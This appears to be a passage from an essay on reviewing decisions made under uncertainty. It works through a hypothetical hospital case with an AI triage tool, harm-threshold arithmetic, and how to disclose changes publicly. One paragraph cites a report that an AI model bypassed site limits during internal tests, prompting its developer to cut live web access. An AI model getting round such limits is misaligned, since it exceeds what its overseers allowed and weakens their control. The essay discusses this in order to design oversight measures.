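Suppose that on a busy Thursday evening the hospital manager estimated a 5% chance that the triage tool was faulty and left it running. It was faulty, and a patient with sepsis died. The review should begin with what she could have known that evening. Reviewers should secure the email, the queue lengths and her notes before they interview anyone, because people's memories quickly shift to fit the outcome. They should also ask what she could have found out with little effort. Otherwise people will learn that it is safest not to check. Perhaps the supplier's error log would have confirmed the fault in twenty minutes, but no night manager had access to it. For AI agents, reviewers also need logs that the agents cannot alter.

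Next, the reviewers should judge the threshold as well as the case. On a busy night the harm threshold was about 17%, so leaving the tool on at 5% was the right decision, and the death does not change that. Whether the threshold was right depends on how it performed over many warnings. Suppose the hospital received 40 warnings about the tool in two years, all on busy nights. Managers switched it off after 8 of them, and 2 of those faults were real. They left it on after the other 32, and only one of those faults, Thursday's, was real. With a harm of 100 for a missed threat and 20 for a false alarm, the total harm was 6 × 20 + 1 × 100 = 220. The harm would have been 37 × 20 = 740 if managers had switched the tool off after every warning, as the dead patient's family may demand.

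Some of the 32 faults may have gone unnoticed, so the reviewers should test how much the conclusion depends on the count. The old rule is still better than switching off every time unless at least six of the 32 were real.

Reviewers can do this sum only if someone counted the opposite error, here the six needless shutdowns. An inquiry into a death will not hear from the patients who waited longer on those nights, so the reviewers have to find them in the records. After Tumbler Ridge, the equivalent would have been to count the harmless people OpenAI would refer to the police under its looser rule.

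Hospitals and companies rarely wait for a review before they act, and often they shouldn't. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after finding the cases it published in October. An emergency measure like this can outlive its purpose as easily as an old safety rule. The company may also learn less about how its models behave on the real web if it tests them on a closed copy. Whoever orders such a measure should therefore set an expiry date and say what would justify renewing it. A developer might restore access once its models can read live pages but cannot submit anything to them.

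Last, the organisation should publish what it changed and later report whether the change happened. Early figures should come as a range with the date of the next update, so that a number that grows from 1,200 to 16,700 looks like counting and not like a cover-up. The hospital's notice might read:

> On 12 March a patient died after our triage tool ranked her too low. A manager had received a warning that evening and judged a fault unlikely. Given what the manager could have known, her decision followed our rule, which we have kept. We found that night managers could not see the supplier's error log, which would have revealed the fault. They have had access since 2 April. We switched off all our AI tools on 13 March, and by 27 March we had checked each of the others and turned them back on. In the past two years we switched the triage tool off needlessly six times, and we are still working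 out who was harmed by the delays. On 1 October we will publish how many people were harmed and how many times managers have used the log.
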